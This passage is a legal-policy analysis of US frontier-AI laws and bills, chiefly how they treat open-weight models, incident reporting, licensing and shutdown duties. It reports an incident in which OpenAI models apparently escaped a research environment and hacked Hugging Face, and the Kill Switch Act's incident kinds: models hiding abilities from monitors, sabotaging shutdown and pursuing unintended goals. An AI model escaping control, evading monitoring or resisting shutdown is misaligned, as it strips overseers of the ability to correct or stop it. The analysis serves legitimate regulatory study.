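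The final text of SB 53, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. This is SB 1047's compute threshold without the $100 million cost condition, so falling computing prices will not take large models out of the law. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

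Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report includes the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

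A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough to deploy a model, and responds to incidents. The law prescribes the topics, and the developer sets the standards. If the developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to missing documents and unreported incidents. Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties but face no civil penalty.

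### The shutdown disclosure of July 2025

SB 53 contained a control test for part of 2025. The version that went to the July hearing required a developer to describe how it would monitor and respond to incidents "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The committee added a requirement that the developer disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies it "owned and controlled".

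The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, not have the ability to do so. It explained that open-weight models are not under the developer's control and so "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance". That is true of downloaded copies, but a developer that publishes weights often runs a hosted service too. The amendment's wording handled this distinction better than the committee's explanation because it referred to copies. Moonshot, for example, would have had to disclose whether it could switch off Kimi K3 on its own servers.

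The final law omits the amendment. Its list of framework topics mentions neither shutdown nor control, and includes only "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Lawmakers also removed the independent audits that the July amendments would have introduced in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later committee analysis, *SB 53*.

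A large developer can still include a shutdown procedure in its framework, and would then have to follow it, but a developer with no such procedure no longer has to disclose that. The missing disclosure matters more for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because it is already well known that a developer cannot shut down copies that other people run.

### New York's ban on risky releases, and its removal

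The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

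Like SB 1047's ban, it would probably have blocked an open-weight release only if the model became dangerous after tampering. The developer had to test whether modification could make the model more dangerous. The text applied a control test only to cybersecurity, requiring the developer to describe its protections for models "within the large developer's control".

The June text also protected developers from blame for harm caused by other people's misuse unless three conditions held. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

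An open-weight developer could have argued that a terrorist attack was possible but not probable. The attorney general could have replied that someone was almost certain to remove the safeguards, and that hosting the model would have been a reasonable security measure. It is hard to predict which argument a court would have preferred.

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it substantially. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so its ban seems to have been formally in force for about a week. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the Act's entire main article with provisions that mostly copy SB 53 and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

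| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Testing for dangerous modifications | Required | Not specifically required |
| Court orders to stop violations | Available under the Act | Not mentioned |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
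| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The amended Act is slightly stricter than SB 53 in a few places. A developer must describe its framework "in detail" and report incidents sooner, and a new state office can add reporting requirements. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a share of the office's costs. This is the only condition in the Act that could stop a release outright, and any developer willing to identify itself can meet it.

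### What Illinois added

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but Latham & Watkins, another law firm, dates the signing to 7 July. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and requires nearly the same framework and transparency report.

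Its main addition is an annual audit of each large frontier developer by an independent third party. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, not whether a model is safe to publish. An audit could still be useful for open-weight models. An auditor with access to unredacted documents can find out whether the developer ran tests on tampered versions, but would check this only if the developer had promised those tests in its framework.

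According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. Like New York, Illinois requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they deploy a frontier model in the state.

### Publishing weights as deployment

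All three laws define deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a frontier model so that they can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Publishing weights clearly meets this definition. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so Z.AI's sharing of GLM-5.3 with selected security partners before its wider release would probably not have counted as deployment.

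Illinois also excludes access for "researching" the model. A developer might therefore publish weights under a research-only licence and argue that it had not deployed the model. This argument would be weak if anyone could download the weights, because the developer would know that many people would use them for other purposes. It would be stronger if the developer gave the weights only to universities that had applied for them.

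A more important gap concerns staged releases. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model" or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. If K3 is a frontier model, Moonshot had to publish a report by 16 July. But by 27 July the model was neither new nor modified, so on a literal reading, releasing the weights required no further report, even though it created risks that the hosted service did not.

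Calling a model "new" each time it becomes available to the public in a new form stretches the word, though a regulator could argue for that reading. A large developer's framework partly fills the gap, because it must explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and publishing weights is a form of deployment.

SB 53 does not prohibit the release of any model, however dangerous. A large developer can restrict itself by promising in its framework, for example, not to publish weights that would help people make biological weapons. Breaking the promise could cost it $1 million. But the developer could loosen its framework before publishing the weights, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

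SB 53's rule against misleading statements may have more effect than its disclosure duty. The law does not specifically require developers to test tampered versions of their models, so a report that never mentions tampering could satisfy the disclosure duty. But if a developer tested only whether its model refused dangerous requests, then announced that publishing the weights posed little catastrophic risk, the attorney general could call the statement materially misleading. The developer's defence would be that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this becomes harder to argue as more developers learn how cheaply people can remove refusals.

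### Incidents involving copies the developer cannot see

SB 1047's final text required incident reports only for models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The three state laws have no such limit. They require a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", which on its face includes incidents on other people's computers.

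The duty to report incidents does not require an open-weight developer to monitor the computers on which other people run its model. In California, the developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the risk. An open-weight developer can meet all these deadlines because they start only when it learns of the incident or risk.

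It is less certain that a modified copy still counts as one of the developer's own models. The definition of catastrophic risk suggests that it can. That definition covers harm to which the developer's "deployment" of a model materially contributes, and a criminal could not have tampered with the weights if the developer had not published them. Hochul seems to have expected some reports on modified models. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that a report on a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. But she referred to such a report "if any", which leaves open when a report is compulsory, and the amended Act does not include her sentence.

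The laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and some hardly ever apply to published weights.

| Kind of incident | Application to someone else's copy |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights, causing death or injury | Rarely applies, because an open licence authorises access and modification |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Applies if publication materially contributed to the harm |
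| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Probably applies if the model escapes its user's control |
| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring | Does not apply, because the developer is not monitoring the copy |

"Loss of control" more naturally describes a model that acts against the wishes of whoever is running it than a developer's loss of control over the weights, because a developer that publishes weights has given up control deliberately. The second reading is possible in theory, and under it every death linked to a published model might count.

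The threshold for harm is high. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model and uses it to attack a water utility, injuring ten people. If the criminal directs the attack throughout, it is probably not a critical safety incident, because too few people are hurt and the model is under human supervision.

New York's June text would have required developers to report malicious use of a model's weights and critical failures of the controls that limit modification, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer that learned of a tampered version giving detailed help with weapons might have had to report it before anyone was hurt. The final laws generally require a report only after death, injury or catastrophic damage. An early report could have allowed the authorities to warn hosts and download sites, though it could not have led to a recall of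 the copies.

Those hosts may be the first to notice misuse, but they have no duty to report it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. If one of the other companies selling access to K3 caught a customer planning an attack with it, the RAISE Act would not require the company to report this to New York, though it could do so as a member of the public.

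The newsletter post *More on SB 53* discusses whether the original developer must update its transparency report when an unaffiliated third party, perhaps anonymous, substantially modifies its model. The developer probably does not have to, because the duty applies when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, and the original developer does not deploy a version that a stranger has made and uploaded.

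### Who becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning

The three laws count training compute in the same way. A model's total includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This settles one case that SB 1047 left open. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 5×10^25, the total of 1.4×10^26 makes it a frontier model.

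The clause is harder to apply when different people carry out the original training and the later modification. Suppose the open-weight model from the SB 1047 examples was trained with 2×10^26 operations, and someone spends $600 on computing to remove its safeguards. The modified model's total training compute still exceeds 10^26 operations, but it is unclear whether that person has become a frontier developer.

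SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a broad reading, someone who modifies another developer's open-weight model can pass the threshold through the computing used to train the original, because the clause counts "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out, and the "preceding foundation model" could be anybody's. On a narrow reading, based on the words "has used, or intends to use", only the modifier's own computing counts.

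| Modifier's training | Original model, trained by someone else | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | 2×10^26 | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| 4×10^25 operations | 2×10^26 | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| 1.2×10^26 operations | 2×10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 5×10^25 operations | 9×10^25 | Frontier developer | Not covered |

The narrow reading is better. If everyone's computing counted, the words about what the person "has used" would add little, since a finished frontier model has passed the threshold by definition, although they would still help to cover a developer partway through training. The drafting history also supports the narrow reading. In the July 2025 amendments to SB 53, the clause counted modifications without mentioning who made them, and lawmakers later added the words "the developer applies". California's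 legislature also declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It is unlikely to have meant that every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large open-weight model must publish a transparency report.

Illinois' wording is a little more favourable to the broad reading. It omits the phrase about what the person has used and covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court could still hold that someone who spends $600 has not used that much computing power.

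The choice of reading matters most for large companies outside the AI industry. Suppose a bank with $5 billion in revenue fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model to help its call-centre staff. On the broad reading, the bank becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a framework for preventing catastrophes, regularly send states its assessments of risks from internal use and, in Illinois, hire an auditor every year. On the narrow reading, it has none of these duties. A hobbyist has less at stake even on the broad reading, since the basic report is short and the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers.

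The narrow reading can also leave nobody responsible for a model. In the last row of the table, two companies have together built a model with 1.4×10^26 operations, but neither has used more than 10^26, so neither is responsible for it. This reading also sets a higher threshold for modifiers than SB 1047 or the EU's one-third rule. At $6 million per 10^25 operations, someone who fine-tuned the 2×10^26 model would have become responsible for the result under SB 1047 after spending $18 million. They would become its provider under the EU rule after spending about $40 million, and a frontier developer under the state laws only after spending more than $60 million.

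Law firms and policy groups have mostly summarised the clause without taking a side. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, describes the threshold as the cumulative total of initial training and later fine-tuning, which is true of the model on either reading. New York's June text had avoided the problem by requiring that a large developer itself had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models.

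State officials can clarify the clause. New York's new office can issue rules, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider how easily people can tell whether the law covers them, and must take advice from the open-source community and others. A sentence confirming that only a modifier's own computing counts would protect small modifiers, and another could assign responsibility when several companies build a frontier model in stages. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows much of the wording of the state definitions and would displace all three laws, according to the online post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

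### Which open-weight developers are covered

These laws apply the 10^26 compute threshold to each model separately, so a large company can have models that fall outside them. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but its Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of the compute threshold. If Meta published the same model today, it would not need to publish a transparency report. OpenAI's duties for its largest hosted models extend to gpt-oss only if gpt-oss also passed the threshold. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

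Distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) can produce an open-weight model that falls outside the laws. New York's June text would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million and its developer was large enough. The amendment removed this rule, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training compute passes 10^26 operations.

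Chinese developers have no exemption. New York's law applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. If anyone can download a model's weights, some New Yorkers will run it there. California's SB 53 has no special rule for foreign companies. If Moonshot used more than 10^26 operations to train K3, it had to publish at least the basic transparency report when it launched the model in July 2026. If Moonshot and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in 2025, it also needed a framework and had to summarise its risk assessments.

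K3's size alone does not show whether it is a frontier model. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model, so a developer could decide privately that its model falls below the threshold, and outsiders would have to estimate whether it was right. California's Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

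A developer can report the required information in a model card, the document that usually accompanies a release, as long as it publishes the card on its own website. It does not have to report what an attacker could do with the weights, although OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss.

California could sue a Chinese developer that ignored SB 53, but might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. The state would have more leverage over a developer that sells a hosted service to American customers. Even then, a fine of up to $1 million would not remove the weights from circulation, and American companies hosting the model could keep offering it.

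## Licence revocation and hosting duties in California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio. For about two months, until SB 1000 replaced the rule on 30 September 2026, it also required developers to revoke the licence of any licensee who removed the labelling function from a model. This is impossible under a standard open-source licence. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to act against people who modify their models.

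### The revocation rule of 2024

The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, a bill by Senator Josh Becker. A second bill, AB 853, postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The Act applied to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. The covered provider is usually the developer.

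A covered provider had to put a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio that its system created. This is a label that software can read but people do not normally notice. It gives the names of the provider and the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Text does not need a label. The provider also had to offer a free tool for checking whether its system had made a piece of content.

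The original text of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the system capable of adding the label. If a provider knew that a licensee had removed this capability, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

This rule suits a company that licenses its model to a few corporate customers. The company knows who they are, negotiates their contracts and may run the model for them on its own servers, where it can end their access.

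Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a popular image generator under the Apache licence. Another company downloads the model, removes the labelling function and announces this on its website. The developer has already broken the Act by publishing under a licence that does not require anyone to keep the labelling function. Once the developer reads the announcement, it has 96 hours to revoke the company's licence, but the Apache licence is irrevocable and the company has not breached it. The penalty is $5,000 for each day of violation, or about $1.8 million for a year.

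The developer could have avoided this by writing its own licence, with a labelling requirement and a right to terminate. The Act therefore ruled out standard open-source licences for popular models that make images, video or audio, but it did not amount to a ban on open-weight models. Even a revocable licence would have given the developer only grounds to sue. SB 1047's control test would have excused the developer from acting on the company's copy, but the Transparency Act had no equivalent.

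### SB 1000's first drafts

Becker introduced SB 1000 in February 2026 to update the Act before it took effect. Early versions of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, made the revocation rule stricter.

| Text | Time limit | Provider's duty when it knows of a violation | Licence terms required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942, 2024 | 96 hours | Revoke the licence | Keep the labelling capability |
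| SB 1000, February 2026 | 48 hours | Revoke the licence | Make sure the system includes the required labelling data |
| SB 1000, 9 June 2026 | 72 hours | Terminate the authorisation of an "identifiable" licensee | Comply with the Act and accept termination for violations |
| SB 1000, 21 August 2026 (enacted) | 72 hours | Terminate the authorisation of an "identifiable" licensee or send a notice | None |

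The June amendments made concessions that matter for open-weight developers, all of which are in the enacted law. The provider has to act only against an "identifiable" licensee. The bill does not define the word, but it presumably excludes an anonymous account on a download site. The provider must act on what it knows about licensees' use of the system, but has no duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" that use.

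The amendments also changed the labelling duty. Earlier texts required a label in all content the system created, and allowed for technical difficulty only in what the label contained and how hard it was to remove. The June text requires the label only "to the extent it is technically feasible". This wording covers the whole duty, although *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the change as a clarification about the information in the label.

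That qualifier matters if a downloaded copy still counts as the provider's system, because the provider can publish a model that labels its output by default but cannot make a stranger's modified copy do so. The Act has rules for licensees who modify a system, which implies that providers may let other people have one. Officials are therefore unlikely to read the labelling duty as an effective ban on publishing weights, though a strict one might argue that permanent labelling is feasible if the provider hosts the model and keeps the weights private.

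None of these concessions solved the licensing problem. A developer that knew of an identifiable violator still had to terminate the violator's authorisation, and the June text required every licence to allow this.

### The dispute over open-source licences

In June, the code-hosting company GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. The coalition objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that developers can safely build on each other's work. It also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It pointed to the EU's code of practice on transparency as an alternative, under which it is enough to tell downstream users about good practice in the model's documentation.

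Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected the objection in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He argued that the point was moot because no widely used generative AI system is free software, and that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent. He added that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor impose further terms, so a company could release a model under the MIT licence plus a term that satisfied the Act.

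Kühn also argued that the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay free, already allows for such conflicts. It ends automatically for anyone who violates it. If a legal obligation makes it impossible for a distributor to follow the licence, the distributor "may not convey [the software] at all".

Everyone who downloads an open-weight image generator under the Apache licence receives an irrevocable licence. His argument that these systems are not free software is correct by his own strict standard, but it does not make that licence revocable.

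Kühn's point about extra terms shows that a developer could comply, but only by giving up the standard licence. A critic who replied to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) on social media objected that a licence restricting how people may modify the software is no longer open source. The critic added that under the 2024 rule, a developer that revoked an ordinary open-source licence would itself be in breach, since such licences allow modification. The GPL clause supports Kühn's argument even less, because it resolves the conflict by stopping distribution, which is what the coalition feared.

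WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, sided with Kühn in a letter to Becker on 17 August. It called termination "the only tool available" once a licensee has removed the labels, and asked lawmakers to keep the clause. Its concern about modified copies was reasonable. The Assembly committee's analysis describes how people have used open-source models to build cheap "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. But lawmakers could instead put a duty directly on the person who removed the labels.

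### The enacted wording

The Assembly passed the amended bill 72 to 0 on 25 August, and the Senate agreed to it 40 to 0 on 27 August, according to the official record. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it took effect immediately as chapter 861 of that year's statutes. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the strengthening of the Transparency Act among that day's new laws.

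The enacted text no longer requires any particular licence terms. The provider must tell licensees about their duties under the Act when it grants the licence. An open-weight developer could presumably do this in a file that accompanies the weights. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to terminate the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.

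In the example, the developer would send the notice. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the company would then have 96 hours to restore the labels or stop using and distributing the model, and to tell the developer which it had done. If the company did neither or didn't tell the developer, the developer would have to inform the attorney general.

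The developer can do all of this under an irrevocable licence. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, and a copyright licence does not excuse anyone from obeying it. A notice is now also stronger than termination, because only a notice triggers the licensee's duty to fix the system or stop.

According to an Assembly floor analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the "notice-and-cure" procedure takes account of "common digital licensing practices". The coalition had therefore won its main point, although the official analyses list no opposition to the bill. SB 1000 also barred earlier lawsuits from continuing if the conduct was no longer a violation.

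The new rule fits a principle that the policy writer Derek Slater proposed in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), while the bill was on the governor's desk. He argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and that lawmakers should not broadly require developers to monitor and control what other people do with their work. He does not want to exempt open software from all regulation. His example is a California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages when they set up an account. Volunteers maintain some versions of Linux that have no central accounts, so lawmakers revised the rule to leave out software that recipients may copy, modify and redistribute.

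Under SB 1000, the developer passes on what it knows, and the licensee, who controls the modified copy, has to fix it. But a duty based on knowledge gives a developer a reason not to find out. That may be acceptable for image labels, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, where a developer's ignorance could lead to many deaths.

### The end of the million-user threshold

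SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so a covered provider is now anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The old threshold was hard to apply to open-weight models because a developer cannot count the people who use downloaded copies. Becker justified removing it on the grounds that labelling costs little compared with developing a model.

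That is true for a company that trains a model from scratch, but less so for a student who fine-tunes one cheaply and posts the result. The student arguably "produces" a new system and would therefore have to label its output and offer a verification tool. The enacted text lets providers link to someone else's tool, as long as the link is easy to find in the system's user interface. But a file of weights has no user interface, so it is unclear whether a link on the download page would be enough.

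The change also weakens WITNESS's case for termination. A company that publishes a modified image generator is now arguably a covered provider itself, however few users it has. It would then have its own duty to label and face the daily penalty. Licensees as such do not face that penalty, so one that ignored a notice might otherwise owe only $5,000 for the violation.

### Hosting platforms from January 2027

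AB 853 added a duty for websites and apps that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly make available systems that omit the required labels, as ComplexDiscovery's *California’s AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe’s Article 50* (2026) explains. SB 1000 left this duty unchanged, but the duty now covers many more models because the labelling requirement applies to small providers too.

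A download site can comply much more easily than the original developer could under the revocation rule, because it can delete a file from its own servers. The word "knowingly" means it probably does not have to test every uploaded model. But if the attorney general passes on a developer's report about an unlabelled version, the site knows about that version and must take it down. A cautious site might also refuse any image generator whose uploader does not promise that it adds labels, which would burden hobbyists more than large companies.

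A site may find it hard to tell whether a model complies. WITNESS describes Content Credentials, the main labelling technology, as cryptographically tied to the exact contents of a file. The weights therefore cannot add them, and separate software has to do so after the model has produced an image. If a developer uploads weights without that software, the site could be offering a system that omits the labels even though the developer's own service adds them. It would be sensible to judge the weights together with the code and instructions that come with them. A hidden pattern trained into the model would avoid this problem, though people who modify the model could remove it.

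Unlike a notice or a revoked licence, removing a modified model from a download site works even when the person who modified it is anonymous, but existing copies stay in circulation.

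## Shutdown orders and audits in the federal bills of 2026

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but none of the three state frontier-model laws does. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives revived the idea in July 2026 with two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies that host powerful models to be able to switch them off. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, and it treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a new risk assessment. Neither bill contains a control test, but the Kill Switch Act covers only companies that run a hosted service, and the FRONTIER Act limits who has to obey an emergency order.

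### The hack behind the AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked the download site Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

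Lieu also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. All these incidents involved models whose developers had kept the weights private. In August, Lieu said that Congress should pass the bill by the end of the year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

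### Companies that host a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered technology as an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the act only if it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, offers that technology to others through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

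A cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model trained by someone else is covered if it earns enough from it, whereas SB 1047 and the state laws regulate developers and mostly do not regulate hosts. A developer that only publishes weights is not covered, however powerful its model. The government could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism", but a company that only offers a file does not operate the copies that other people run.

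The table assumes that the model passes the $100 million threshold and that the company's revenue from it is high enough.

| What the company does | Covered by the Kill Switch Act? |
|---|---|
| Hosts its own model and keeps the weights private | Yes |
| Publishes weights without hosting the model | No |
| Hosts its own model and publishes the weights | Yes, but its duties for downloaded copies are unclear |
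| Hosts a model that another company published | Yes |
| Runs a downloaded model only for its own staff | No |

Under this approach, if a company fine-tunes Kimi K3 and sells access to the result, the company that operates the service has the duties. The modifier's spending on training doesn't matter, because the definition counts the computing power used to develop the system without specifying who used it. A modified copy on a private computer has no covered operator.

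The thresholds need somewhat more precise wording. A host might earn $600 million from a hundred open-weight models without earning $500 million from any one of them, and the phrase "from such technology" leaves it unclear whether to add the amounts. The bill also values computing at the "prevailing" price without fixing a date. If that means the current price, the $120 million model from the SB 1047 examples would count as a $24 million model after an 80% fall in prices, and the law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous. SB 1047 avoided this by measuring the cost at the start of training.

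### A company that both hosts and publishes

The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop running its model, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

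Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from its hosted model and also publishes the weights. No clause limits the shutdown duty to copies on the company's own servers, so a duty to be able to shut down "such technology" could, read literally, include every downloaded copy. That would effectively ban the company from publishing the weights, while a company without a hosted service could still publish identical ones.

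The narrower reading is better. The duty concerns a covered technology "of such covered entity", which suggests the one the company operates. Cutting off users and suspending accounts also make sense only for a hosted service. The requirement that a company receiving a shutdown order notify each "operator or user" of the technology, as far as practicable, might imply that the order also concerns other people's copies, but "operator" could equally mean a customer that has built the hosted model into its own product. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by limiting the duty to copies that the company operates or has someone else operate on its behalf.

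Only one clause mentions how a company makes weights available. Homeland Security must update the definitions of covered companies and technologies within 90 days of the bill's enactment and every year after that. One of the factors it must consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The clause does not specify how this factor should change the definitions. The department could exclude downloaded copies, or it could try to extend the shutdown duty to companies that only publish weights. No such company could comply, so extending the duty would effectively be a ban by regulation. A court might doubt that Congress meant to leave such a large decision to one item in a list of factors.

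### What can trigger a shutdown order

The bill allows Homeland Security to issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The department must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The incident requirement makes the bill narrower than Politico's description of it as giving the government power over models it considers too dangerous.

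There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The model's conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, and a developer or operator did not intend that conduct.
- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

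Incidents during structured testing do not count. This leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion covers an escape like OpenAI's, which began in a test and ended on another company's computers. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released.

An incident involving a downloaded copy of a model could lead to an order against the developer. Suppose a criminal tampers with a copy and uses it for a cyberattack that causes $100 million in damage. Although the criminal intended the attack, it arguably fits the definition because the developer did not. If the developer also hosts the model and is large enough, it would have to report the attack within 15 days of learning of it. Homeland Security could then order the developer to restrict its hosted service, but this would not affect the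 criminal's copy. The order could still be sensible if the attack revealed a weakness that the hosted version shares, but it would have to be proportionate to the incident.

Removing a model's safeguards would not be a covered incident in itself. The definition of loss of control covers a model altering its own safety restrictions without permission, but not a person altering them through fine-tuning.

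The power could be more useful after a developer launches a model as a hosted service but before it releases the weights. The bill's list of measures that an order "may include" is not exhaustive, so Homeland Security could arguably tell a covered company to postpone releasing the weights. But a covered incident would have to occur first, and Moonshot published K3's weights only eleven days after launching the model.

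A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support such a bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to join.

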